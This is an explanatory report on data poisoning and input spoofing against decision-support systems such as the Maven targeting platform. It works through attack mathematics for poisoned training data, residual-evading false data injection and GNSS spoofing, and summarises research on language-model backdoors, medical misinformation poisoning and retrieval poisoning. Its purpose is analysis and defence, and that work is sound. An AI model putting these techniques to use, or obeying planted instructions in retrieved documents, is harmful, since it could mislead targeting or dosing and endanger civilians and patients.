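# Data poisoning and input spoofing attacks on machine decision-support systems

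## What decision-support systems do with data and how false data gets in

A decision-support system is software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Doctors use such systems to help with diagnosis, and armed forces use them to plan supplies, track enemy movements and choose targets. The decision-maker rarely looks at the raw data, so anyone who can falsify it can influence the decision without breaking into the software. Attackers have two main ways to do this. In data poisoning, they alter the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves wrongly. In input spoofing, they feed a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real.

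*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when developers wrote large decision trees by hand. Such programs follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A false fuel reading makes it return a false range, but it has no training data to poison. Newer systems contain models that developers train on large volumes of data, so an attacker can poison the training data as well as falsify the inputs.

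*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) does not count a system as decision support when it physically controls something, such as a missile in its last seconds of flight. No person is using the output of such a system to make a decision.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024, the US headquarters for the Middle East fed its copy of Maven from 179 data sources. The sources include drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes received by a moving radar into an image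 of the ground. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven also takes in troop records and supply data.

The system produces a map with things marked on it. Automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies objects such as vehicles in sensor data, draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the box and compare, by time, distance and fuel, the aircraft or guns that could strike the target, and the software proposes a ranking. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how intelligence analysts then review the highlighted images, officers choose and approve targets, and units fire. After human approval, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

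The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that by its own account did not go very well. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. In a talk reported by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, took place between those two dates. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets in the operation's 38 days, or about 340 a day.

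Every combatant command, or top-level joint headquarters, now uses Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting. A March 2026 memo ordered officials to give it a permanent place in the defence budget (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised staff at all levels on 1 October 2026 and that the Coast Guard included Maven in its plans the next month. This information comes from officials who are promoting the system, and having an account does not mean that someone uses Maven to pick targets. Still, such wide access means that one false record could reach many users.

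A much-repeated figure is that, in exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco reports this as a gain in efficiency, and it probably is one, although it compares an exercise with a real war. It also means that far fewer people handle each piece of data before a decision, and nobody has published a count of the errors the larger staff caught.

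### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a radar satellite passes over a row of trucks parked beside a village. An adversary can first interfere with the signal itself, before any software processes it. A transmitter on the ground can send the radar false echoes, so that the image shows trucks that do not exist. It can also jam the radar, drowning the signal in noise so that the receiver gets no usable reading. If a drone takes the picture instead, the attacker may target its positioning. Drones commonly rely on satellite navigation systems such as GPS, which compute position from the travel times of satellite signals. If the attacker spoofs those signals, the picture of the trucks is genuine but its coordinates are wrong.

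The image then goes to a recognition model, which an attacker may have corrupted months earlier by poisoning its training data. The model learns to recognise a truck from examples that people collected and labelled. Probasco counts at least 21 private companies that helped develop the XVIII Airborne Corps's version of Maven, and interviewees suggested as many as 70. These numbers are not evidence that any company delivered bad data, but the military cannot monitor everyone who handles its training data. The problem is larger for language models, whose developers gather text from the open web. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes how an attacker could buy lapsed web domains that a training set still points to and put new content there. A supplier could also tamper with the finished model directly, which NIST classes separately as model poisoning.

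False data can also enter through documents. Maven includes language-model tools, and one of them, Maven Threads, works on files that users upload. Such tools usually search a collection for passages relevant to a question, then pass them to the language model along with the question. If an analyst asks who uses the road by the village, a planted report in the collection can change the answer without anyone altering the model. Planting false documents in a collection used this way is called retrieval poisoning. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which means a planted document can contain a hidden command as well as a false statement. It cites research in which a single crafted document was enough for the attack to work.

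Next, the system merges its sources. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a case in which software combines intercepted messages, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts by nearby civilians reporting unusual troop movements. The posts are by far the easiest of these to fake. An outsider without access to the satellite can still write posts that seem to confirm what it recorded, making a doubtful detection look solid. Probasco and colleagues warn that a similar distortion can occur without an enemy, when one platform floods the data stream with readings from a single sensor and both people and computers give that sensor too much weight.

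The same sketch ends with the analyst getting a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. Every entry depends on earlier data. If the record of buildings omits a clinic, the estimate of civilian harm will be too low, even if the radar image is good. A false position for a friendly unit can push the wrong strike option to the top. The error may then spread to other users, because one of the six functions by which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define these systems is sharing one body of data among many users. Another is passing data directly to other military software without retyping, which removes a common source of mistakes but also a chance for a clerk to notice something odd.

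As the last safeguard, analysts are supposed to check the labels that the software proposes. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people under time pressure can hardly verify such recommendations independently. Neither text measures how often analysts catch a wrong label. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should have corrected it. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the U.S. Army describes plans for an eight-hour operator course, so training for the job may be short.

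### Poisoning, spoofing and plain error

Some forms of data poisoning are harder to detect than others. The crudest is to alter labels, for instance by marking pictures of ambulances as troop carriers. NIST calls this label flipping and notes that an attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the data to ruin a model. Anyone who rechecks the labels can spot it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct and changes the inputs, perhaps by adjusting pixels so slightly that an ambulance still looks like an ambulance, so rechecking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. NIST considers this the more realistic threat where outsiders supply the examples and someone else labels them, as when antivirus companies classify files that anyone may submit.

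A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present in the input. In the first published demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images. The trained model then put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The attacker has to alter the training data and later get the trigger in front of the sensor, but the model can pass its ordinary tests because the test images do not contain the trigger. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance is usually noticed because the model's accuracy drops.

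Experimenters report two numbers, the poisoning rate and the attack success rate. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added, so 50 altered images in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 0.5 per cent. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the corrupted system gives the output the attacker wants. A success rate means little without a baseline, since a poor model will sometimes misclassify an ambulance as a troop carrier even without an attack.

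Jamming leaves a receiver with no usable reading, which its operator can usually notice, while spoofing produces a reading that looks normal. The standard protection against spoofing is a residual check, which raises an alarm when a system's measurements disagree with one another. For example, a satellite navigation receiver needs signals from four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, so it can use a fifth signal to check whether they are consistent. If the five signals do not fit a single position, at least one is wrong.

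Spoofing and poisoning can overlap when a system learns from the data it receives in operation. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants that engineers regularly retrain on recent sensor readings because the machinery slowly changes. An attacker who falsifies those readings during the retraining period teaches the detector to treat an attack as normal. Any military system that learns from its own operational data would have the same weakness.

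None of these terms covers errors that no attacker caused. Outdated data, meaning records that were once correct but no longer are, are at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Honest error is a broader category. Soldiers using Maven noticed that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and Probasco reports that they worked with the developers to improve it. Language models produce false statements that sound confident. Older methods had faults too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air-strike planning done with spreadsheets and slides, where mismatched versions risked killing civilians or friendly troops.

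In their guidance for organisations running AI, the NSA (2025) and partner agencies treat maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Drift is the gradual departure of incoming data from the data the model learned on. A planted record and a stale one can look the same on screen, so telling them apart takes evidence about where the record came from and who changed it. The remedies also differ, because regular updates will fix much outdated data, but an attacker can adapt to the update routine.

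### Situational awareness

Military writers use "situational awareness" for almost any good picture of a battlefield. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in 1995, with three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. In the example of the trucks, an officer at the first level knows there are six vehicles by the village. At the second level, the officer takes them for a supply column, and at the third, the officer expects them to leave at dusk.

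Each level depends on the one below, so a false echo that adds trucks to the image corrupts all three. A poisoned classifier or a planted document may leave the first level intact and attack the second, so that the officer sees trucks that are really there but doesn't realize they belong to an aid agency. Jamming blocks perception, but the officer knows that information is missing, which is useful. After successful spoofing, the officer is wrong and has no reason to doubt. Because decision-support systems now do part of the work at every level, an officer can be confident in a complete picture without having perceived any of it directly.

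### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can prove that a given alarm will miss a given false signal, provided that its assumptions hold. Experiments are needed to show whether anyone can produce that signal. Training experiments and field trials show that an attack is possible, but usually with access that the researchers granted themselves. A high success rate in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how often real attackers gain such access.

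Monitoring shows how often attacks happen, but it only counts those that leave a trace. Spoofed navigation signals reach every receiver in range, and some receivers keep records. A poisoned training set emits no such signal, so a lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence of safety for poisoning than for spoofing. Experiments with people test whether users notice false data, but they use simulated tasks in which no lives are at risk.

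Only an investigation can show what a particular piece of false data caused, but it covers one event, takes place after the harm, and depends on the logs investigators can obtain. Legal analysis takes the facts as given and determines who would be legally responsible for the harm. Tests of defences show which known attacks a defence stops, but their results tend to become outdated. NIST cites one group that broke 13 published defences against manipulated inputs by tailoring each attack to the defence.

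A claim that poisoning or spoofing killed civilians requires evidence that the attack could work on the system in question, that somebody carried it out, and that the false output changed the decision to strike.

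## Theory: when false data changes the answer without setting off an alarm

An alarm for false data needs something to compare the data with. People who train a model usually test it on examples whose answers they know, and a satellite navigation receiver checks its measurements against one another. Given exactly what the attacker controls and how the software turns data into an answer, one can work out mathematically which falsifications will go undetected. For both the model and the receiver, this is easiest to follow with least squares, the standard way of fitting a model to data that do not quite agree. The software picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

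### Poisoning as one optimisation inside another

In a poisoning attack the attacker chooses some of the records, and the developer then fits the model to all of them. The attacker therefore has to work out in advance where that fit will end up. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as two nested problems. Let D stand for the clean records, P for the poisoned ones and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer finds

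θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

and the attacker looks for

P = the poison that maximises W(V, θ*(P)).

L is the error on the training data, clean and poisoned together. W is the error the attacker wants to cause, measured on a separate set V of clean examples. The attacker can influence W only through the developer's solution θ*, so testing a new P requires refitting the model.

Suppose planning software predicts how many truckloads of water (y) a unit uses from its number of companies (x) by fitting a straight line through the origin. The least-squares slope is the sum of all x·y divided by the sum of all x². For the accurate records (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,5), both sums are 55, so the slope is 1, or one truckload per company. An attacker then adds the record (10,0), which claims that ten companies used no water. The first sum stays at 55, the second rises to 155, and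 the slope falls to 55/155, about 0.35. The software now recommends fewer than one and a half truckloads for four companies, instead of four.

Records with a large x affect the slope most because its formula squares x. The developer might add a range check that rejects any x above 5. The attacker's best record is then (5,0), assuming y cannot be negative, and it still cuts the slope to 55/80, about 0.69. If the check also rejects any y outside the honest range of 1 to 5, the best record is (5,1) and the slope is 0.75. The checks reduce the damage, but the attacker can still use the most damaging values they allow. Jagielski and colleagues restricted their own attacker in the same way, keeping every poisoned value within the range of the training data.

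A false record can pull the fitted line towards itself, which makes it harder to find by searching for the record that fits worst. After the attack with (10,0), the line misses the false record by 3.5, but it misses the honest record (5,5) by almost as much, 3.2.

One false record among six is a poisoning rate of 17 per cent. If the file held a hundred copies of each honest record, a single false record at (5,0) would lower the slope by less than half a per cent. For this model, the effect depends on the share of false records rather than their number. Training experiments can test whether the same is true of large neural networks.

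### From spam filters to optimised poison

The idea of data poisoning is older than today's models. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits Barreno and colleagues with introducing it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that sends out spam containing a competitor's name until a spam filter treats the name as a sign of spam and discards the competitor's genuine messages. Nelson and colleagues had already described spam filters as a target in 2008.

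In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to calculate training examples that increase a model's error. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the training examples closest to it or on the wrong side of it. Biggio and colleagues took a picture of a handwritten 7 and labelled it as a 1. They then calculated how the boundary would shift if the picture changed slightly, altered the picture in the direction that raised the error fastest, refitted the model and repeated these steps until the error stopped growing. The bottom of the 7 gradually straightened, making the digit look more like a 1.

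The training set had 100 pictures. In the runs shown in the paper, adding one picture raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, far more than the wrong label did before the optimisation. With such small sets, the results varied widely between runs. In a separate test with artificial data and a straight boundary, the error kept growing as the false point moved away, and the search stopped only at the corner of the permitted area, much as the best false water record was at the limit of the range check.

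Jagielski and colleagues studied linear regression, the general form of the water example, and let the attacker change both the inputs and the recorded answers. In a computer test on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, their attack changed the predicted doses of three-quarters of the patients by an average of 93 per cent, and those of a tenth of those patients by 359 per cent. They note that studies rarely assume a poisoning rate above 20 per cent, since real attackers seldom control more of the data than that.

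All of this depends on solving the nested problem, which is hard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) points out that the attacker has to predict how the new points will change the model during training, and that an exact solution is generally infeasible. Biggio's step-by-step search finds a good poison but doesn't guarantee the best one, so an experiment in which such a search fails is weak evidence that a model is safe.

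### Passing the developer's test

The attacks so far are easy to detect. A slope of 0.69 is wrong for every unit, so a developer who has held back a few genuine records will notice. A model with millions of parameters, unlike a line with a single slope, can be wrong about four companies and right about all the rest.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, give the attacker's problem for this case. The attacker now chooses P to minimise

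L(V, θ*(P)) + L(T, θ*(P)).

V again contains clean examples with their correct labels. T contains the attacker's targets with the labels the attacker wants, such as pictures of an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier. For a backdoor, the pictures in T carry the trigger. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary examples, and the second makes it fail on the targets. Ordinary tests measure only the first term, which the attacker has kept small.

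The formula assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn both the ordinary task and the planted exception, so it does not prove that a suitable P exists for a given model. Deep neural networks often have this flexibility. Zhao and colleagues describe them as able to memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse at the rest.

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. A neural network first converts a picture into a list of internal features and then classifies those features. The attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled picture of a troop carrier until its features nearly match those of one particular ambulance. The model learns to label those features "troop carrier", so it gives the ambulance the same label. According to Cinà and colleagues, this approach assumes that the developer retrains only the final classifying stage. If training also changes how the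 network computes features, those of the two pictures may no longer match, and the attack may fail.

For networks trained from scratch, researchers replace the full nested problem with approximations. In one, they design the poison so that a training step on it moves the parameters in the same direction as a step towards the desired mistake. These approximations made targeted attacks on large networks feasible. But in 2022, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether attacks meant to ruin a deep network's overall accuracy could do serious damage in practice. The known methods required the attacker to alter a large part of the training set.

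### False measurements that agree with one another

The theory of spoofing has a sharper result, and it comes from electricity supply. Control rooms estimate the state of a power grid from meter readings, and they have more readings than unknowns so that faulty meters show up. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can defeat that safeguard. Their starting point is the standard measurement model

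z = Hx + e.

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities, z is the list of m readings, and e is the random error of the meters. H is a table of numbers that gives the readings each state of the grid would produce. The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives precise meters more weight. The residuals are the differences z − Hx̂ between the actual readings and those that the estimate implies. The residual check computes their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold from the spread of normal meter errors and the rate of false alarms they will accept.

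Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some list c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate has moved by c, but the residuals are unchanged because Hc is the change the meters would have shown if the real state had changed by c. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold low enough to flag the altered readings would also flag the original ones.

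For example, three range finders might measure the distance to the same vehicle as 100, 101 and 99 metres. H is a column of three ones, the estimate is the average, 100, and the residuals are 0, 1 and −1, with an overall size of about 1.4. If an attacker adds 50 to the first reading, the estimate rises to about 117 and the residuals become roughly 33, −16 and −18. Their overall size is now about 41, which any sensible threshold will catch. If the attacker adds 50 to all three readings, the estimate rises to 150 but the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1.

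Two false readings are the most awkward case for a defender. With readings of 150, 151 and 99, the average is about 133, and the genuine reading, 99, has the largest residual, −34. The alarm goes off, but software that responds by discarding the reading with the largest residual throws out the 99 and averages the other two, which agree almost perfectly, to get 150.5. Power engineers already knew that several related errors could make a good meter look bad, and had developed more elaborate methods to identify the bad measurements. Liu and colleagues point out that those methods still relied on the residual check to detect that something was wrong.

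An attacker who controls too few sensors for a perfect match can still exploit the tolerance that the check leaves for noise. If the threshold in the example were 5, someone who controlled only one range finder could add nearly 6 metres to its reading without setting off an alarm, which would shift the estimate by nearly 2 metres. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, attackers could introduce larger errors this way in large grids than in small ones.

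In a perfect attack, Hc must be zero at every meter the attacker cannot reach, so each of those meters imposes one condition. Since c has n numbers, a nonzero solution always exists when there are fewer than n conditions, that is, when the attacker controls more than m − n meters. For the three range finders, that means all three. In a power grid, an attacker who chooses meters carefully can need far fewer, because each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities and the false readings need to be consistent only locally. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, 10 were enough in most cases to plant a chosen error in one quantity, and no quantity required more than 27. But when the meters were picked at random, an attacker with less than about a tenth of them had almost no chance of a perfect attack.

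The reasoning behind the theorem still applies to software that merges radar images, intercepted messages and social media posts, although the theorem itself does not apply directly because such software does not usually solve a linear equation. Agreement between sources is evidence against falsification only to the extent that an attacker could not have tampered with all of them.

### The consistency check in navigation receivers

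Satellite navigation uses the same mathematics. The readings are the measured distances to the satellites, and the unknowns are the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. The residual check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. With a single satellite system, a receiver needs four satellites to compute a position, five to detect one faulty signal, and six to identify and exclude it (Joerger and Pervan, 2016, *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*).

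In the range finder example, all three sensors measure the same value directly, which the model represents as a column of ones. The check can be written using combinations of readings in which the true value cancels out, such as the difference between two sensors. Three sensors give two independent differences. Adding the same amount to all three readings leaves both differences unchanged, so the check cannot detect the change.

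*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes a second common version of RAIM alongside the residual check. The receiver computes its position several times, leaving out different satellites each time, and compares the answers. This method catches a single bad signal well, but like the residual check, it cannot detect a = Hc, because every subset of the satellites gives a position shifted by the same c.

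Civil aviation adopted RAIM to guard against faults such as a failing satellite. Joerger and Pervan calculate its reliability from the probability of each fault, and they allow designers to set aside combinations that are rare enough. This is reasonable for accidents because many satellites rarely fail together in a way that points to one wrong position. A spoofer produces that combination on purpose, so the calculated reliability does not carry over to attacks. Multiple errors cause trouble even when they are uncoordinated. *A Modified Residual-Based RAIM Algorithm for Multiple Outliers* calls this the camouflage effect and treats it as the main reason the residual check performs worse with multiple faults.

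*GNSS Spoofing and Detection* (Psiaki and Humphreys, 2016) separates crude spoofers from self-consistent ones. A crude spoofer sends one or more false signals without making the full set of signals fit together, and RAIM can detect the mismatch. A self-consistent spoofer picks a false position and time, then gives each signal the delay it would have at that position and time. Distance is not a linear function of position, so for a large jump the false amounts are not exactly Hc, but the signals still fit the false position as well as the real ones fitted the true position. *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth* (Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues) reaches the same conclusion about the spoofer tested there, which leaves the residuals small while the position goes wrong.

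An attacker can produce consistent signals without calculating them, by recording all the satellite signals at one place and rebroadcasting them. The victim's receiver then reports the position of the recording antenna and a time slightly behind the true time. Psiaki and Humphreys note that this can also work against encrypted military signals, because the attacker repeats the code without having to know it.

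The defence is to add a measurement that the attacker cannot falsify. An early American study, *GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, suggested adding altitude from air pressure for times when the satellites were badly placed for a check. A barometer adds a row to H whose measurement a radio transmitter cannot alter. The spoofer then has to keep the altitude roughly right but can still shift the victim's computed horizontal position. Motion sensors constrain the false position more, though *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) cites work on attacks that drift slowly enough to evade detection by receivers that also use such sensors.

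### What the attacker must know and control

Both theories assume that the attacker has a good deal of information. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data. They call this generally unrealistic but defend it as a way to find the worst case. A real attacker could collect similar data, train a substitute model, design the poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the real model. Cinà and colleagues report that such transfers often succeed under mild conditions, but that feature-matching clean-label attacks become less effective when the attacker does not know how the target model computes its features. Some attacks also require the exact picture that the model is supposed to misread. Nobody can know months ahead what the light, angle and weather will be in a picture taken by a camera over a battlefield.

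To attack a power grid, the attacker needs H, which depends on how the grid is connected at that moment. Those connections change with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre knows them. Many of the meters are behind fences. The calculation also uses a linear approximation of electricity flow that becomes less accurate in large grids. Liu and colleagues concluded that such attacks did not pose an immediate threat to real grids.

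Satellite navigation is much more exposed on both counts. The equivalent of H follows from the satellites' positions, which they broadcast to everyone. All the signals enter the receiver through one antenna, so a single transmitter can falsify every reading at once. Getting the receiver to accept the false signals is the difficult part. An attacker can jam it first and then let it lock on to the stronger false signals, but jamming is easy to notice. A less noticeable takeover starts with false signals aligned with the real ones, which requires knowing where the victim's antenna is. Theorems about residuals don't cover the takeover, and only trials with real receivers can show how often it works.

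The proofs also cover only the estimate, not how an operator judges it. Liu and colleagues warned that false readings could reduce operators' situational awareness, but expected that experienced staff might spot an anomaly the software had missed. An operator who knows that a vehicle was 100 metres away a second ago has reason to doubt a reading of 150 metres, even if the three sensors' readings match.

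## Training experiments with language models and medical decision aids

In the water-supply example, one false record lost nearly all its effect once the file held hundreds of honest ones. Earlier research on language models similarly assumed that poisoning depends on the attacker's share of the training text, and set that share at a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 per cent. If that assumption were right, poisoning would get harder as models grew, because larger models need more training text and even a small percentage of it would soon be more than anyone could plausibly plant.

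### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and repeated every run with three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

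The researchers planted a simple backdoor: a model that learned it would write normally until a trigger phrase appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the continuations. They considered the backdoor to be working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

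The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest models were no harder to poison than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

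Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution and help explain why the number of poisoned examples matters and not their share. That can't be the whole explanation, because models of the same size were about as easy to poison with half or twice the clean text. The kind of behaviour being taught probably matters too. In the water example, every honest record contains information about the slope, so it moves the fitted line closer to the true one. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

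In a further experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1 and 5 per cent, but success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over a certain number of separate steps.

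The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase, and it scored close to an unpoisoned model on standard language tests.

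Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers first trained the model until the backdoor succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them, so it remains unclear how much clean training would remove a backdoor.

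Gibberish and a sudden change of language are simple behaviours that any user would notice. An attacker who wanted to corrupt a targeting tool would need something subtler, such as making the model describe an aid convoy as a military supply column whenever a certain phrase appears in a report. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours take more documents. They also didn't put the models poisoned in early training through realistic safety training, which might remove the backdoor, and they call earlier findings on whether it does inconclusive. Their largest model is far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The study is good evidence that a bigger training set doesn't by itself protect a model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would corrupt a finished product.

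### Warfarin doses

The 2018 study by Jagielski and colleagues measured the damage from data poisoning in clinical terms, using models that predict doses of warfarin, a drug with a narrow margin between too little and too much. The researchers took 1,400 records from a public data set of 5,700 patients and trained regression models on a third of them, about 470. The models predicted each patient's weekly dose from personal details, genes, other medicines and the reason for treatment. The researchers then added false records until these made up between 4 and 20 per cent of the training data.

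At 20 per cent, with one of the regression methods, the predicted dose changed by at least 139 per cent for half of the patients. (The paper's text calls this figure and the 93 per cent for three-quarters of the patients averages, but its table shows that they are quantiles, so each is the smallest change in its group.) A rise of 139 per cent would take a patient from the median dose of 30 milligrams a week to about 72 milligrams. At 8 per cent, which takes only about 40 false records in a training set of this size, the dose still changed by 75 per cent for half of the patients.

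In the 2020 follow-up, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, a lower poisoning rate of 2 per cent still reduced the number of patients who would have received an acceptable dose by up to 22 per cent.

In the main 2018 experiments, the attacker knew the training data, but this turned out not to be essential. When the researchers designed the poison on a substitute set of patient records and used it against the real set, the error was 9 per cent higher with one regression method and 30 per cent higher with another.

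A hospital could have caught this attack by testing the model on patients with known correct doses. The danger is greater where staff regularly retrain a model on incoming data without repeating the test each time. Both warfarin studies used only existing records, so no doctor saw the false recommendations. A doctor might well question a dose that had more than doubled.

### Medical misinformation in training text

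*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber, Yang and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2025, reports the best-known medical experiment with language models. According to TechSpot, the researchers started with The Pile, a large text collection that developers often use for training, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 per cent of the documents in The Pile touched on these topics. The researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles, replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one field with them, and trained models on the altered collections. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

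When the researchers lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001 per cent of the training data, more than 7 per cent of the answers still contained false information. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as saying that this share, one million of 100 billion tokens, took 2,000 false articles about vaccines and led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the increase was in answers to adversarial prompts, so it isn't a rate for ordinary patients' questions.

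None of these accounts states whether the 4.8 per cent increase is relative or in percentage points, and the difference is large. If it is relative, the clean model gave harmful answers almost as often as the poisoned one, and the attack at this level was weak.

Ordinary tests didn't reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Neither changing the models' instructions nor training them further to follow instructions repaired them. The warfarin attack, by contrast, showed up in the first measure a developer would look at.

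NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher works, describes the attack as one on popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. According to TechSpot, the researchers altered copies of The Pile and estimated that attacking a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate scales up both the number of articles and the amount of training text by a factor of 20, so it assumes that the attack's effect depends on the articles' share of that text.

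The poisoned share of the training data may matter for misinformation even though it hardly mattered for backdoors, because a false claim about vaccines has no trigger and competes with all the accurate text about vaccines in the data. Souly and colleagues' result therefore may not mean that far fewer articles would be enough to plant misinformation. Neither study tested whether the share matters for misinformation. If it does, the easiest subjects to poison would be obscure ones with little accurate text about them, such as a particular village or a minor militia.

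### How a planted document reaches the answer

Poisoned training text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, while a false document in a searchable collection can work as soon as the software indexes it. For tools that already search documents, the medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes hidden instructions in retrieved text as often more pressing than poisoned training data. The experiments below mostly use false statements instead of instructions, so the planted text looks more like an ordinary document.

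To find passages for a question, the software converts the question and every text in the collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the few texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted document therefore works only if the search ranks it among the closest texts and the model then bases its answer on the document's false statement rather than on the other texts.

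Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to design texts both to be found by the search and to produce the false answer. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for this kind of system.) Part of each text resembles the expected question, and the rest supports the false answer. The researchers also tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. Texts that only repeated the question came up in every search but produced the false answer 3 per cent of the time. When the texts contained only the false statement, the search found about half of them, and the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The combined texts succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

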